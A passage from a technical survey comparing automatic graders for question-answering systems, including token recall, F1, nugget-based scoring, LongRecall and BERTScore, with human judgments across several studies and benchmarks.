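| Median score of correct answers | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
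| Mean score of wrong answers | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.273 | 0.473 | 0.600 | 0.675 |

Token recall correlated with human grades more strongly than every other word-overlap score in the study, and more strongly than BERTScore (0.319) and a model trained to recognise equivalent answers (0.537). It also had a higher correlation than containment (0.525), so partial credit seems to help. Only the two LLM judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had higher correlations than token recall.

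F1 gave correct answers low scores mainly because they were wordy. Of 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or lower, 61% said more than the reference, which lowers F1 but not recall. The next most common problem, at 11%, was an open-ended question such as "what was the watergate scandal?", which recall doesn't solve.

The study reports in one place that 39% of correct answers pass when the pass mark is an F1 of 0.5, and in another that 39% fail. The first must be right, because the median F1 of correct answers was 0.33, so more than half of them fell below 0.5.

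Since 80% of the answers were correct, a grader that accepted everything would have agreed with people 80% of the time. GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, so its mean scores for correct and incorrect answers are its hit rate and false-alarm rate, which imply about 89% agreement with people.

Even the correlations depend on the base rate. When people give only two verdicts, a score with no tied values cannot reach a Spearman correlation of 1. If it puts every correct answer above every wrong one, its correlation is

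$$\sqrt{3b(1-b)}$$

which is 0.69 for this sample. A yes-or-no judge that makes no mistakes scores 1. Token recall has many ties at 0 and 1, so its ceiling lies somewhere between the two. Some of GPT-4's lead over recall, 0.675 to 0.600, may therefore come from the measure itself.

#### How recall changed the ranking

The study then used recall to compare the four models with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an older type of system that researchers train separately on each set of questions. These are the scores on the full question sets, from 0 to 100:

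| Model | NQ-Open F1 | NQ-Open recall | HotpotQA F1 | HotpotQA recall | TopiOCQA F1 | TopiOCQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 | 33.5 | 57.5 | 26.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 66.8 | 34.3 | 67.4 |
| Llama 2 | 9.8 | 59.3 | 15.2 | 69.8 | 22.8 | 61.4 |

On NQ-Open, Llama 2 ranks last by F1 but first by recall. GPT-3.5 scores far below FiD on F1 in all three sets but 3.5 to 6.2 points above it on recall. FiD learned to write answers in the style of the reference answers, so its answers score well on F1 for being short as well as for being right.

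The recall ranking is more plausible, but the study couldn't confirm it. Four models are too few for a meaningful rank correlation, so the human grades can only be used to check recall on individual answers, and nobody graded FiD's answers. Chance matches could also explain some of the reversal, because wrong answers in the human-graded sample had an average recall of 0.23. If half of each model's answers on NQ-Open were wrong, and Llama 2's wrong answers averaged 0.1 more recall than FiD's because they were longer, that alone would account for Llama 2's 4.8-point lead.

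Wang and colleagues do have human grades for a similar comparison. They graded FiD with exact match and four OpenAI and Microsoft systems with containment, on NQ-Open and on quiz questions from TriviaQA. The figures are the percentage of answers accepted:

| System | NQ-Open, people | NQ-Open, word matching | Gap | TriviaQA, people | TriviaQA, word matching | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 9.7 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 |
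| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 14.8 | 78.4 | 71.0 | 7.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.0 | 57.9 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 76.7 | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 78.8 | 61.8 | 17.0 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 14.5 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 8.0 |

On TriviaQA, word matching scored every system about eight points lower than human graders did, so the two rankings are the same. On NQ-Open, it scored FiD about 10 points lower and the others about 15 points lower, which put FiD ahead of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, although the human graders had ranked ChatGPT higher. This supports the view that strict matching favours FiD, at least against GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show whether Llama 2 deserved first place.

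Wang and colleagues conclude that no automatic grader ranked the systems as people did, but their TriviaQA figures contradict this. They also list a second set of human scores for NQ-Open, and at least one of those scores must be wrong. GPT-3.5's score in that set is 19.6 points above its word-matching score, but word matching and people disagreed on only 15.2% of its answers, so the gap can be at most 15.2 points.

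#### Correct is not the same as complete

The 2023 results provide little evidence about completeness. References average 2.2 words in NQ-Open and 2.5 in HotpotQA, and 800 of the 1,200 graded answers came from those two sets. A reference that short usually states one fact, which an answer either includes or omits. TopiOCQA references are longer, but at an average of 11 words they are still only a sentence.

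The graders also judged whether an answer was correct and met the user's need, not whether it covered everything in the reference. In some cases, mostly from TopiOCQA, the user asked for an artist's songs, the reference listed five or six, and the model named one or two. The graders accepted these answers. Token recall scores them low, which the study counts as disagreement with the graders, although the low score accurately reflects how little of the reference they cover.

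### Tests with newer models

All four models in that study date from 2022 or 2023 and are far weaker than today's. The newer tests against human grades use scores related to token recall, but not plain recall. Ross and colleagues used recall, but compared it with an LLM judge's verdicts rather than human grades.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 on reading questions. Two of the researchers graded the answers to 200 questions, then discarded 39 questions because their reference answers were wrong. For the remaining 1,288 answers, the average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for token F1 with a pass mark of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. The prompt encouraged models to reason step by step, which tends to make answers longer and so lowers F1. Recall would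 probably have correlated better with the human verdicts, but the study didn't test it.

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, measured both levels of agreement. They collected questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine that many people there could answer but few outsiders could. Models answered in the local language and in English, and two people graded each answer. On the text questions, the results were:

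| Score | Agreement on ranking systems | Agreement on single answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF (shared runs of characters) | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so the exact difference between them means little, but ROUGE-L was clearly much better at ranking systems than at marking single answers. Even the system-level result is rough. Each ranking seems to have had only five models, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of five lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.9. An average of 0.83 is therefore equivalent to between one and two such swaps per ranking.

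Libovický and colleagues suggest that word overlap did well because many of the answers contain names. chrF probably did better than ROUGE-L because of inflection. The endings of names change in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, and chrF compares characters, so the part of a name that stays the same still counts as a match.

The newest models appear in a test from October 2026. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, asked for lists of three to ten facts, such as the awards that a film had won. People graded 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5. A program first paired each item with the most similar item in the reference, and then two graders marked the pairs:

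| Grader | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 with a pass mark of 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.735 |
| LLM judge | 92.8% | 0.793 |

On average, people accepted between 16% and 39% of the items in an answer, depending on the model, so a grader that rejected everything would have had fairly high agreement. Kappa is a better measure of agreement here, and ROUGE-1's kappa is only slightly lower than the judge's. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran note that the items are mostly names, dates, numbers and titles, which models rarely paraphrase. Splitting the list also prevents words in one item from matching words in another. Word overlap can therefore still work well with current models when each comparison involves only one short item.

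### Choosing a pass mark

A developer who wants to judge each answer correct or incorrect, rather than report an average score, needs a pass mark. The sound way to choose one is to have people grade a sample of answers from the same systems to the same kind of question. For each possible mark, the developer then counts how many correct answers would fall below it and how many wrong ones would reach it, and decides which kind of mistake is worse.

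In Qaviar's data, lowering the threshold from above 0.5 to above 0.25 means accepting 747 more correct answers and 1,399 more wrong ones. The lower threshold is better if rejecting a correct answer is at least twice as bad as accepting a wrong one, but the higher threshold is better if the two mistakes are equally bad.

The sample needs enough correct answers and enough wrong ones. If only 15% of 200 answers are correct, each of those 30 changes the hit rate by more than three percentage points. The developer should also test the chosen cutoff on questions that weren't used to choose it, because a cutoff that fits one sample best will usually do a little worse on the next.

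A cutoff that works for one set of answers may not work for another, even if the hit and false-alarm rates are the same. Only 15% of Qaviar's answers were correct, and "above 0.5" agreed with people more often than "above 0.25". If 80% had been correct, as in the 2023 study of chat models, the same rates would give 93.5% agreement for "above 0.25" and 84.0% for "above 0.5". At those rates, the lower cutoff agrees with people more often whenever more than about a quarter of the answers are correct. A cutoff chosen for a weak system could therefore become the wrong one as the system improves.

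The effect of the pass mark also depends on the length of the reference. With a one-word reference, recall can only be 0 or 1, so every pass mark between them gives the same result. With two words, the pass mark only determines whether one match is enough. With 11 words, a pass mark of 0.5 requires six matches, and several of them can be function words if the grader keeps stop words. Qaviar's key averaged 2.2 content words per answer, so many of the 2,146 answers in the band from 0.26 to 0.50 must have scored exactly 0.5. All of those would have passed under a rule of "0.5 or more" and failed under "more than 0.5".

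Longer answers need a higher cutoff for token recall, because they match more words by chance, but a lower one for F1. When Ho and colleagues lowered the F1 cutoff from 0.8 to 0.3, the average correlation with human grades rose from 0.24 to 0.45. At a cutoff of 0.5, the correlation was 0.63 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.24 for answers from Mixtral 8x7B to the same questions.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found the same sensitivity when they compared automatic graders with people on TriviaQA and AmbigQA questions. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, ROUGE-L was among the good graders with a pass mark of 0.1 but among the middling ones with 0.3. At 0.1, an answer that contains the whole reference can pass at up to 19 times the reference's length, compared with less than six times at 0.3. The ranking of the graders also varied across combinations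 of model and question set.

Published pass marks vary just as much. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. Seven give a pass mark for ROUGE, which is 0.3 in two papers, 0.5 in three and 0.7 in two. Of the 61 papers that used any automatic grader, only 14 checked it against human judgments.

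## Agreement with human graders on long and multi-part answers

A short factual answer usually either contains the required name or date or doesn't, but a longer answer can state five facts out of eight. Its grader should therefore find out how much of the reference the answer covers and which facts are missing. A single token-recall score for the whole answer can't identify the missing facts, because it doesn't show which facts the matching words came from. A grader can instead split the reference into facts, compute the overlap for each, and compare the results with people's verdicts.

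### Scoring one nugget at a time

TREC, the contest series that supplied Qaviar's test data, introduced questions such as "What is the Cassini space probe?" in 2003. For each question, an assessor read the systems' responses, did some research and wrote a list of nuggets. The Cassini list has eight vital nuggets and eight optional ones, which TREC called "okay". The assessor then decided which nuggets each response contained, judging by meaning rather than wording.

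Suppose a response contains *r* of the *V* vital nuggets and *a* of the okay ones, and is *l* characters long without spaces. TREC allowed 100 characters per nugget found:

$$R=\frac{r}{V},\qquad P=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{100\,(r+a)}{l}\right),\qquad F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

*P* is a substitute for precision, because assessors could not reliably count every fact in a response. A larger β gives recall more weight. TREC set β to 5 in 2003 and to 3 afterwards.

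A system returned one passage about Cassini's 32 kilograms of plutonium fuel and seven-year journey, and another about the plan to send a probe named Huygens into the atmosphere of Saturn's moon Titan. The assessor found two vital nuggets in the fuel passage, and one vital and two okay nuggets in the Huygens passage. An answer combining both has a recall of 3/8. Its 402 characters are within the 500-character allowance, so *P* is 1 and *F* is 0.40 with β = 3. Padding the answer to 2,000 characters would reduce *P* to 0.25 but *F* only to 0.36.

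*Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) replaced the assessor's yes-or-no decision on each nugget with word overlap. The paper's program, POURPRE, computes the share of a nugget's words that appear in each passage of the response and keeps the highest share. If the nugget is "A B C D" and the passages are "A", "B C D", "D" and "A D", the nugget scores 3/4, because matches from different passages aren't combined. Nugget recall is the average score of the vital nuggets.

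Here is that calculation for the two Cassini passages, counting each word once and keeping stop words:

| Vital nugget | Assessor's verdict | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 kilograms plutonium powered | Present | 2/4 |
| seven year journey | Present | 3/3 |
| send Huygens to probe atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon | Present | 9/10 |
| Titan 4-B Rocket | Absent | 1/3 |
| carries 12 packages scientific instruments and a probe | Absent | 4/8 |
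| explore remote planet and its rings and moons, Saturn | Absent | 3/8 |
| Cassini, NASA's biggest and most complex interplanetary probe | Absent | 3/8 |
| four year study mission | Absent | 1/4 |

The overlaps add up to 4.23, which gives a nugget recall of 0.53, compared with 0.38 from the assessor's verdicts. The five absent nuggets contribute 0.23 of the 0.53. The rocket nugget gets a third of its credit from the word "Titan", which the Huygens passage uses for the moon. No pass mark would sort these nuggets correctly, because the plutonium nugget, which is present, and the instruments nugget, which is absent, both score 0.5. Stemming would help here by matching "kilograms" with "kilogram" and "powered" with "power".

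### How well POURPRE ranked systems

Errors like these don't necessarily spoil a ranking of systems. These are the Kendall's tau correlations between the official rankings and three automatic ones, including results for 2005 from a longer paper by Lin and Demner-Fushman, *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*:

| Contest | Runs | POURPRE | POURPRE with rarity weights | ROUGE-1 |
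|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, β = 5 | 54 | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| 2003, β = 3 | 54 | 0.886 | 0.876 | 0.816 |
| 2004 | 63 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
| 2005 | 72 | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.670 |

The POURPRE columns show its best variant, which averages the scores question by question. Weighting words by rarity (IDF) lowered that variant's correlation every time. Assessors write nuggets as notes, which contain few function words for the weights to discount.

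The ROUGE-1 column uses all of a question's nuggets as one long reference, with stop words removed. POURPRE's lead doesn't seem to come from better word matching, because correlations were about as high when Lin and Demner-Fushman matched each nugget with ROUGE-1 and combined the results under TREC's rules. It helped to keep the nuggets separate, count only vital ones toward recall and penalize length.

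In 2003, with β = 5, POURPRE reversed the official order of 81 of the 1,431 pairs of runs. The assessors' official scores in those pairs differed by at most 0.061, less than the 0.1 needed to be 95% confident that one run was better. In 2005, however, the official scores differed by more than 0.1 in 23 of the reversed pairs.

Part of the decline in 2005 comes from the official score. For a question about the F-16 fighter, the only vital nugget was that the first ones were built in 1974. A response without that date got zero, whatever else it contained. When Lin and Demner-Fushman treated every nugget as vital, the correlation for 2005 rose from 0.71 to 0.81.

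The choice of vital nuggets can also look arbitrary. For the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb, the number of employees was vital but the location of its headquarters wasn't. Lin and Demner-Fushman kept the assessors' decisions about which nuggets were present but reassigned the "vital" labels at random. The new rankings had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 with the official ones, depending on the year and β. Changing which nuggets count as vital can therefore change a ranking about as much as replacing the assessor with word matching.

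### Why copied sentences favour word matching

Nearly all the systems in these contests answered by copying passages from the same collection of newspaper articles. The assessors wrote the nuggets after reading those passages and often reused the wording. A correct response and its nugget therefore tended to share a source, so premise 3 (that an answer stating a fact uses the reference's words for it) was more likely than usual to hold.

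This also explains why stemming made no consistent difference across the contests, despite the Cassini example. Phrases that assessors had copied already matched without it, and when assessors had summarized several articles, the nugget and the response often used different words altogether, so stemming didn't help.

One run in 2005 was written by a trained librarian, who summarized the articles instead of mainly copying passages from them. The assessors ranked it first of 72, but POURPRE scored it much lower. POURPRE put 357 pairs of runs in the wrong order with the librarian's run included and 320 without it. Since the assessors ranked that run first, the 37 extra pairs must be ones where POURPRE scored another run above it, which puts it in about 38th place.

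Today's chat models usually write their own sentences too, so POURPRE's correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 are probably weak evidence of how well it would rank them. Lin and Demner-Fushman give examples of the difficulty. One nugget is "Elizabeth Dole's Press Secretary", and a response calls him a spokesman for Elizabeth Dole. If the grader deletes the apostrophe, "Dole's" becomes "Doles" and only "Elizabeth" matches, for an overlap of 1/4. Another nugget is about capsaicin relieving the pain of shingles. One response is about a different drug, an epilepsy medicine that relieves the same pain, but it still matches at least three of the nugget's six words.

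### Which nuggets are missing

Marton and Radul (2006), in *Nuggeteer*, tested whether word matching can also identify the right nuggets. Their program marks each nugget yes or no based on shared words and word pairs, giving more weight to terms that are rare and don't occur with the question's other nuggets.

An F1 score that counts verdicts instead of words measured how well the program agreed with the assessors. Precision is the share of the program's matches that the assessors also made, and recall is the share of the assessors' matches that the program found.

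| Contest | Correlation of system rankings | F1 of nugget verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, β = 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 2004 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2005 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In 2003 and 2004, the program ranked systems well but was much less reliable about individual nuggets. An F1 of 0.66 could mean that a third of its matches were wrong and that it missed a third of the real ones. The figures are a little too low, because assessors credited the best passage containing a nugget and the program credited the earliest. The 2005 result may be too high, because the runs were anonymous that year and Marton and Radul couldn't keep similar runs from the same institution out of the data used to set up the program.

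They also compared new responses with old ones that contained the nugget, hoping to catch other wordings. One old response called the composer Aaron Copland "Brooklyn-born". A new response quoted the same sentence but stopped just before that phrase, leaving out his birthplace. The program still credited it with the nugget about Copland's birth in Brooklyn in 1900, because the rest of the sentence matched.

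### Lists of names and expert prose

Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, tested verdicts on individual facts with answers from language models. They illustrate the problem with a question about directors who influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The reference names four, with a reason for each:

| Director in the reference | What the answer says | Name matching | Correct verdict |
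|---|---|---|---|
| Federico Fellini | Calls him "Il Maestro" and describes his film *Eight and a Half* | Missing | Present |
| Ryszard Boleslawski | Spells his name Richard Boleslavsky | Missing | Present |
| Jean-Luc Godard | Mentions him only as an inspiration for a present-day director | Present | Missing |
| Bergman (Ingmar) | Names his son, "Bergman Jr." | Present | Missing |

Matching names verbatim gives the answer a score of 2/4, the same as the correct verdicts would, because its two missed matches and two false matches cancel out. But someone who used the verbatim verdicts to find the missing directors would add the two that the answer already names.

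LongRecall, the method that the paper proposes, has three stages:

1. It splits the reference and the answer into facts. In a list, each entry is a fact. In prose, each sentence or clause is one, and a language model replaces words such as "he" with the name.
2. For each reference fact, it looks for similar facts in the answer. It starts with shared words, allowing for small differences in spelling.
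3. A language model checks whether any of these candidates, alone or together, states the reference fact. If none does, the method searches again for candidates with a similar meaning and repeats the check.

Word overlap is still useful because it only finds possible matches, which the language model can reject. "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" shares a name with "Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*" but doesn't state who directed *Inception*. The search by meaning also needs this check because it can pair the Nobel Prize in Literature with the Nobel Peace Prize.

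Ardestani and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o's answers to 500 questions from QAMPARI and 500 from RoMQA, another set whose answers are lists. They also used 200 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to questions from ExpertQA, where the references are paragraphs written for specialists in 32 fields. For the lists, the word-based grader looked for each name verbatim. For the prose, it looked for an unbroken run of shared text more than 40% as long as the fact. These are the F1 scores of the graders' verdicts on the standard test set:

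| Grader | QAMPARI (lists) | RoMQA (lists) | ExpertQA (prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim names or shared text | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all facts in one prompt | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall with Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Verbatim name matching did better on lists than a language model given everything at once, partly because the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to the answer. On prose, string matching found only 1% of the real matches, and LongRecall with Qwen found only 44%.

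In one example from ExpertQA, the reference says that certain workers may be unable to claim compensation for dismissal because of their illegal status. The answer says that South Africa's Labour Relations Act covers only legal employment. A lawyer might see the same point in both sentences, but they share hardly any words. The language models accepted the match, while the human graders wanted something more explicit.

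The 0.01 comes from a grader that requires an unbroken run of matching words, which token recall doesn't. The paper doesn't test token recall, which would surely find more of the real matches, along with more false ones. The lists and the prose also had different word-based graders, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.01 partly reflects the change of grader.

#### Who graded the verdicts

The "correct" verdicts behind these scores came from a language model. Ardestani and colleagues graded 80 pairs of facts from QAMPARI and 80 from ExpertQA, then chose Llama 3.3 70B to grade the rest because, of three models, it agreed best with their majority verdicts. Its kappa was 0.87 on QAMPARI and 0.82 on ExpertQA, about as high as the agreement among the human graders. This is good evidence for using Llama as a grader, but the samples were small and the human graders were developing one of the methods.

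The standard set has 900 cases, sampled in proportion to how often all, several, or only one of the methods had reported a match. This description leaves out facts that no method matched, which make up 3,314 of the 5,687 reference facts in QAMPARI. If some of those facts were in the answers, every method's measured recall is too high.

On a challenging set of 300 cases, name matching falls to 0.27 on QAMPARI, and LongRecall with Qwen falls to 0.76. Half of these cases are matches that only one method had reported, with equal numbers from each method. When another method alone reported a real match, name matching had by definition missed it. The set is useful for studying errors, but it exaggerates how often they happen.

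### German law exams

The best recent evidence in favour of word overlap comes from Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*. They collected written solutions to German law exams, in which a student reads about a case and works out its legal consequences. For each of 15 cases, they took one solution by a person without AI, one by a person with AI help and one by a language model. Three reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing who had written it.

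These are the correlations between automatic scores and the reviewers' average marks. METEOR is an overlap score that weights recall more heavily than precision. MoverScore compares meaning much as BERTScore does. Sentence-embedding similarity turns each whole text into one list of numbers and compares the lists.

| Score | All solutions scored | Language models' solutions only (15) |
|---|---|---|
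| BLEU | 0.70 (45 solutions) | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 (45) | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.72 (45) | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 (15) | 0.59 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 (22) | 0.85 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.32 (22) | −0.01 |

The overlap scores did far better than sentence embeddings. But MoverScore, which also compares meaning, did best, so the result doesn't show that comparing words is generally better than comparing meaning. The samples are also small. With 15 solutions, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 0.9 for ROUGE and from −0.5 to 0.5 for sentence embeddings.

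Nagl and colleagues suggest that overlap did so well on such long answers because these exams have a fixed form. A solution states a legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. It also cites statutes in a standard format, such as "§ 823 Abs. 1 BGB". A student who spots the right issue therefore has to use many of the same words as the model solution.

Their other results let us test this, although an LLM judge gave the grades. ROUGE's correlation with the judge's marks was 0.69 on solutions by 12 language models to the same 15 cases, 0.52 on 581 published exam cases, and only 0.25 on 531 short legal questions, which don't call for the full exam format. Legal vocabulary alone is therefore not enough to produce a high correlation. The short questions also have a yes-or-no answer, and the judge takes off many marks if it is wrong. Changing "yes" to "no" hardly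 affects overlap, which probably explains part of the drop.

Length is another possible explanation, since a longer solution has room for more issues and also for more matching words. A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related among solutions of the same length. If *s* is the overlap score, *g* the human grade and *l* the length,

$$r_{sg\cdot l}=\frac{r_{sg}-r_{sl}\,r_{gl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sl}^2)(1-r_{gl}^2)}}$$

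If length had a correlation of 0.6 with both the ROUGE score and the human grade, controlling for length would lower ROUGE's correlation with the grade from 0.68 to 0.50. Nagl and colleagues report that controlling for length weakened the correlations for overlap scores but didn't remove them, though they warn that the sample is too small for precise figures. Longer answers also weren't always better, since some solutions by leading models ran to more than 2,000 words but got at most half marks for applying the law and for depth.

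A wide spread of quality could also raise the correlation, because it is easier to tell a poor solution from an excellent one than to rank two decent ones. The average marks of the 12 models ranged from 38 to 69. But the spread doesn't explain all the differences between groups. Among solutions that people wrote with AI help, ROUGE's correlation with the judge's marks was only 0.37. The published confidence intervals imply that those marks had a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with 15 for the language models' solutions. That slightly narrower spread would lower a correlation of 0.69 to about 0.64, which is still well above 0.37.

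The grading method probably also increased agreement. The reviewers marked against the same model solution that the overlap scores used, so answers earned marks partly by resembling it. Averaging the marks of three reviewers also removed some noise. The highest and lowest marks for a typical solution were 24 points apart, so a single reviewer was too unreliable for any score to match closely.

BenGER's marks, however, cover much more than completeness. Identifying all the issues earns at most 10 of the 100 points, and the rest are for things such as the right result, legal knowledge and clear structure. A correlation of 0.7 with the total therefore doesn't show that ROUGE could detect when an answer misses an issue.

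### Other long answers that people have graded

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, come closer to grading completeness. People rated 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and for informativeness, which covers missing details as well as needless repetition. The agreement between these ratings and ROUGE-L depended almost entirely on the type of question:

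| Question set | Type of question | Answers rated | Spearman correlation for ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | Factual, with a definite answer | 350 | 0.56 |
| ASQA | Factual but ambiguous, so a full answer covers several readings | 343 | 0.11 |
| ANTIQUE | Open-ended, from Yahoo! Answers | 1,386 | −0.08 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L agreed with human graders slightly better than a GPT-4 judge, whose correlation with them was 0.49 or 0.51 depending on the prompt. On ANTIQUE, ROUGE-L's reported correlation was −0.08. The paper calls these figures averages, but they don't match the averages of the seven models' separate correlations, so they may come from pooling all the answers. For ANTIQUE, averaging the seven correlations gives 0.06, which is also too weak to be useful.

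Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, had doctors grade answers to patients' questions about skin conditions and wounds. The doctors graded completeness, accuracy and overall quality separately. They could see reference answers but were free to disagree with them. ROUGE-1's average correlation with the overall quality grades was 0.06 for skin conditions and 0.10 for wounds. One reference in the skin set reads, in translation, "Consider Plantar wart". A doctor might approve of an answer that calls the condition a verruca and explains how to treat it, even though it shares no content words with the reference.

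Four LLM judges also agreed only weakly with the doctors' completeness grades, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.31. The three larger judges did better on factual accuracy, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.39. The completeness scale had only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), which makes a high correlation harder to reach.

Disagreement among human graders also limits how closely any score can match their ratings. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, compares automatic scores with clinicians' ratings using an intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently raters score the same answers. ROUGE-L reached 0.36, BERTScore 0.44 and a panel of LLM judges 0.47. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43, so ROUGE-L, though the lowest, was not far below it.

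Overlap can separate answers that are very different. *RECOM* (2026), a study of five models' answers to Reddit questions, reports average ROUGE-L F1 scores of 17% to 22%. When the answers were paired with the wrong questions, the scores fell to 12% or 13%. But the ranking of the models depended on the version of ROUGE. Falcon3-10B led on ROUGE-L, while Qwen2.5-7B led on ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, cites a 2019 finding by Peyrard that the versions of ROUGE disagree more about summaries that people rate highly. Overlap is least dependable for comparing good answers with each other, which developers increasingly need to do as models improve.

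### When a correct answer has little choice of words

In these studies, neither the length nor the subject of an answer explains whether overlap agrees with human graders. Overlap worked well on the German exam solutions, which are among the longest texts, but failed on much shorter advice about skin conditions. Within law, ROUGE did well on full solutions and badly on short questions.

The main difference seems to be how much the wording of a correct answer can vary. A list of films has to include their titles, a law student has to cite the statute, and a system that copies newspaper sentences reuses their exact words. A doctor's advice or an explanation on Yahoo! Answers can be correct in many different wordings, and often with different facts.

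Xian and colleagues' results for ASQA support this. ASQA provides both a full written answer and a list of short answers, one for each reading of the question. ROUGE-L against the written answer had a correlation of 0.11 with the human ratings. Checking which of the short answers appeared in the same responses raised the correlation to 0.41, close to the 0.42 for GPT-4o as a judge. The matching rule changed along with the reference, so the list may not account for all of the improvement, but word matching agreed much more closely with the human ratings when it only had to find short items that allow little rewording.

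Many questions call for both kinds of content. The film question asks for directors, whose names have only a few accepted forms, but the reference also says why each one mattered. Matching names could fairly reliably detect when an answer omits Godard, but not whether an answer that mentions him explains what he changed. Matching the words of the reference's explanation, "revolutionized European cinema", would miss an answer that credits him with breaking the old rules of editing.

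## Graders that compare meaning

If the reference says that Godard revolutionized European cinema and the answer says that he broke the old rules of editing, only a grader that compares meanings can connect the two. Five kinds of grader attempt this, and each replaces some of the premises behind token recall with a judgment of its own:

| Grader | What it compares | Premises it replaces |
|---|---|---|
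| Embedding similarity | Each word of the reference with the closest word in the answer | 3 and 4, in part |
| Trained equivalence classifier | A short answer with a short reference | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Entailment check | Each fact with the answer's statements | 2, 3 and 4 |
| LLM judge, whole answer | Question, reference and answer together | 2, 3 and 4 |
| LLM judge, list of facts | Each listed fact with the answer | 2, 3 and 4 |

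Premise 2 is that each needed fact has its fair share of the reference's words. Premise 3 is that an answer stating a fact uses those words, and premise 4 is that an answer using those words states the fact. All five graders still depend on premise 1, that the reference contains what a complete answer needs, so a bad reference makes their grades unreliable too.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context. Words with similar uses get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, on a scale from −1 to 1. BERTScore uses embeddings from BERT, a language model from 2018. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), a survey, gives the calculation, which for recall goes as follows:

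1. Compute an embedding for every word in the reference and in the answer. (BERT splits some words into pieces and treats each piece separately.)
2. Compute the cosine similarity *s*<sub>ij</sub> between each answer word *i* and each reference word *j*.
3. For each reference word, keep the highest similarity.
4. Average these over the *n* words of the reference.

$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij}$$

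If *s*<sub>ij</sub> were 1 for identical words and 0 for different words, BERTScore recall would be the same as token recall, except in how it treats repeated words. BERTScore therefore keeps the structure of token recall and relaxes only the rule for matching words.

Suppose the reference is "pressure is lower". The wrong answer "pressure is higher" might have best similarities of 0.95 for "pressure", 0.95 for "is" and 0.80 for "lower", for a recall of 0.90. The correct answer "there is less atmosphere" might have 0.60, 0.85 and 0.70, for a recall of 0.72. These similarities are invented, but opposites tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in the same contexts. The average also gives "is" as much weight as "lower", so the recall still relies on premise 2. BERTScore can weight words by rarity, but this has the same drawbacks as in token recall.

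Real scores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to read. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the score, therefore rescales them with a baseline *b*, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences:

$$\hat R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{R_{\text{BERT}}-b}{1-b}$$

If *b* were 0.60, the two answers above would score 0.75 and 0.30. The false answer would still score higher, because rescaling never changes the order. Rescaling also doesn't correct for length. A longer answer gives each reference word more chances of a close match, but *b* is the same for every answer.

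In the 2023 study of chat models, BERTScore agreed with human judgments less closely than token recall did. *The illusion of a perfect metric* warns that similarity scores can favour a text that matches the reference's structure but gets the facts wrong.

### Trained equivalence classifiers

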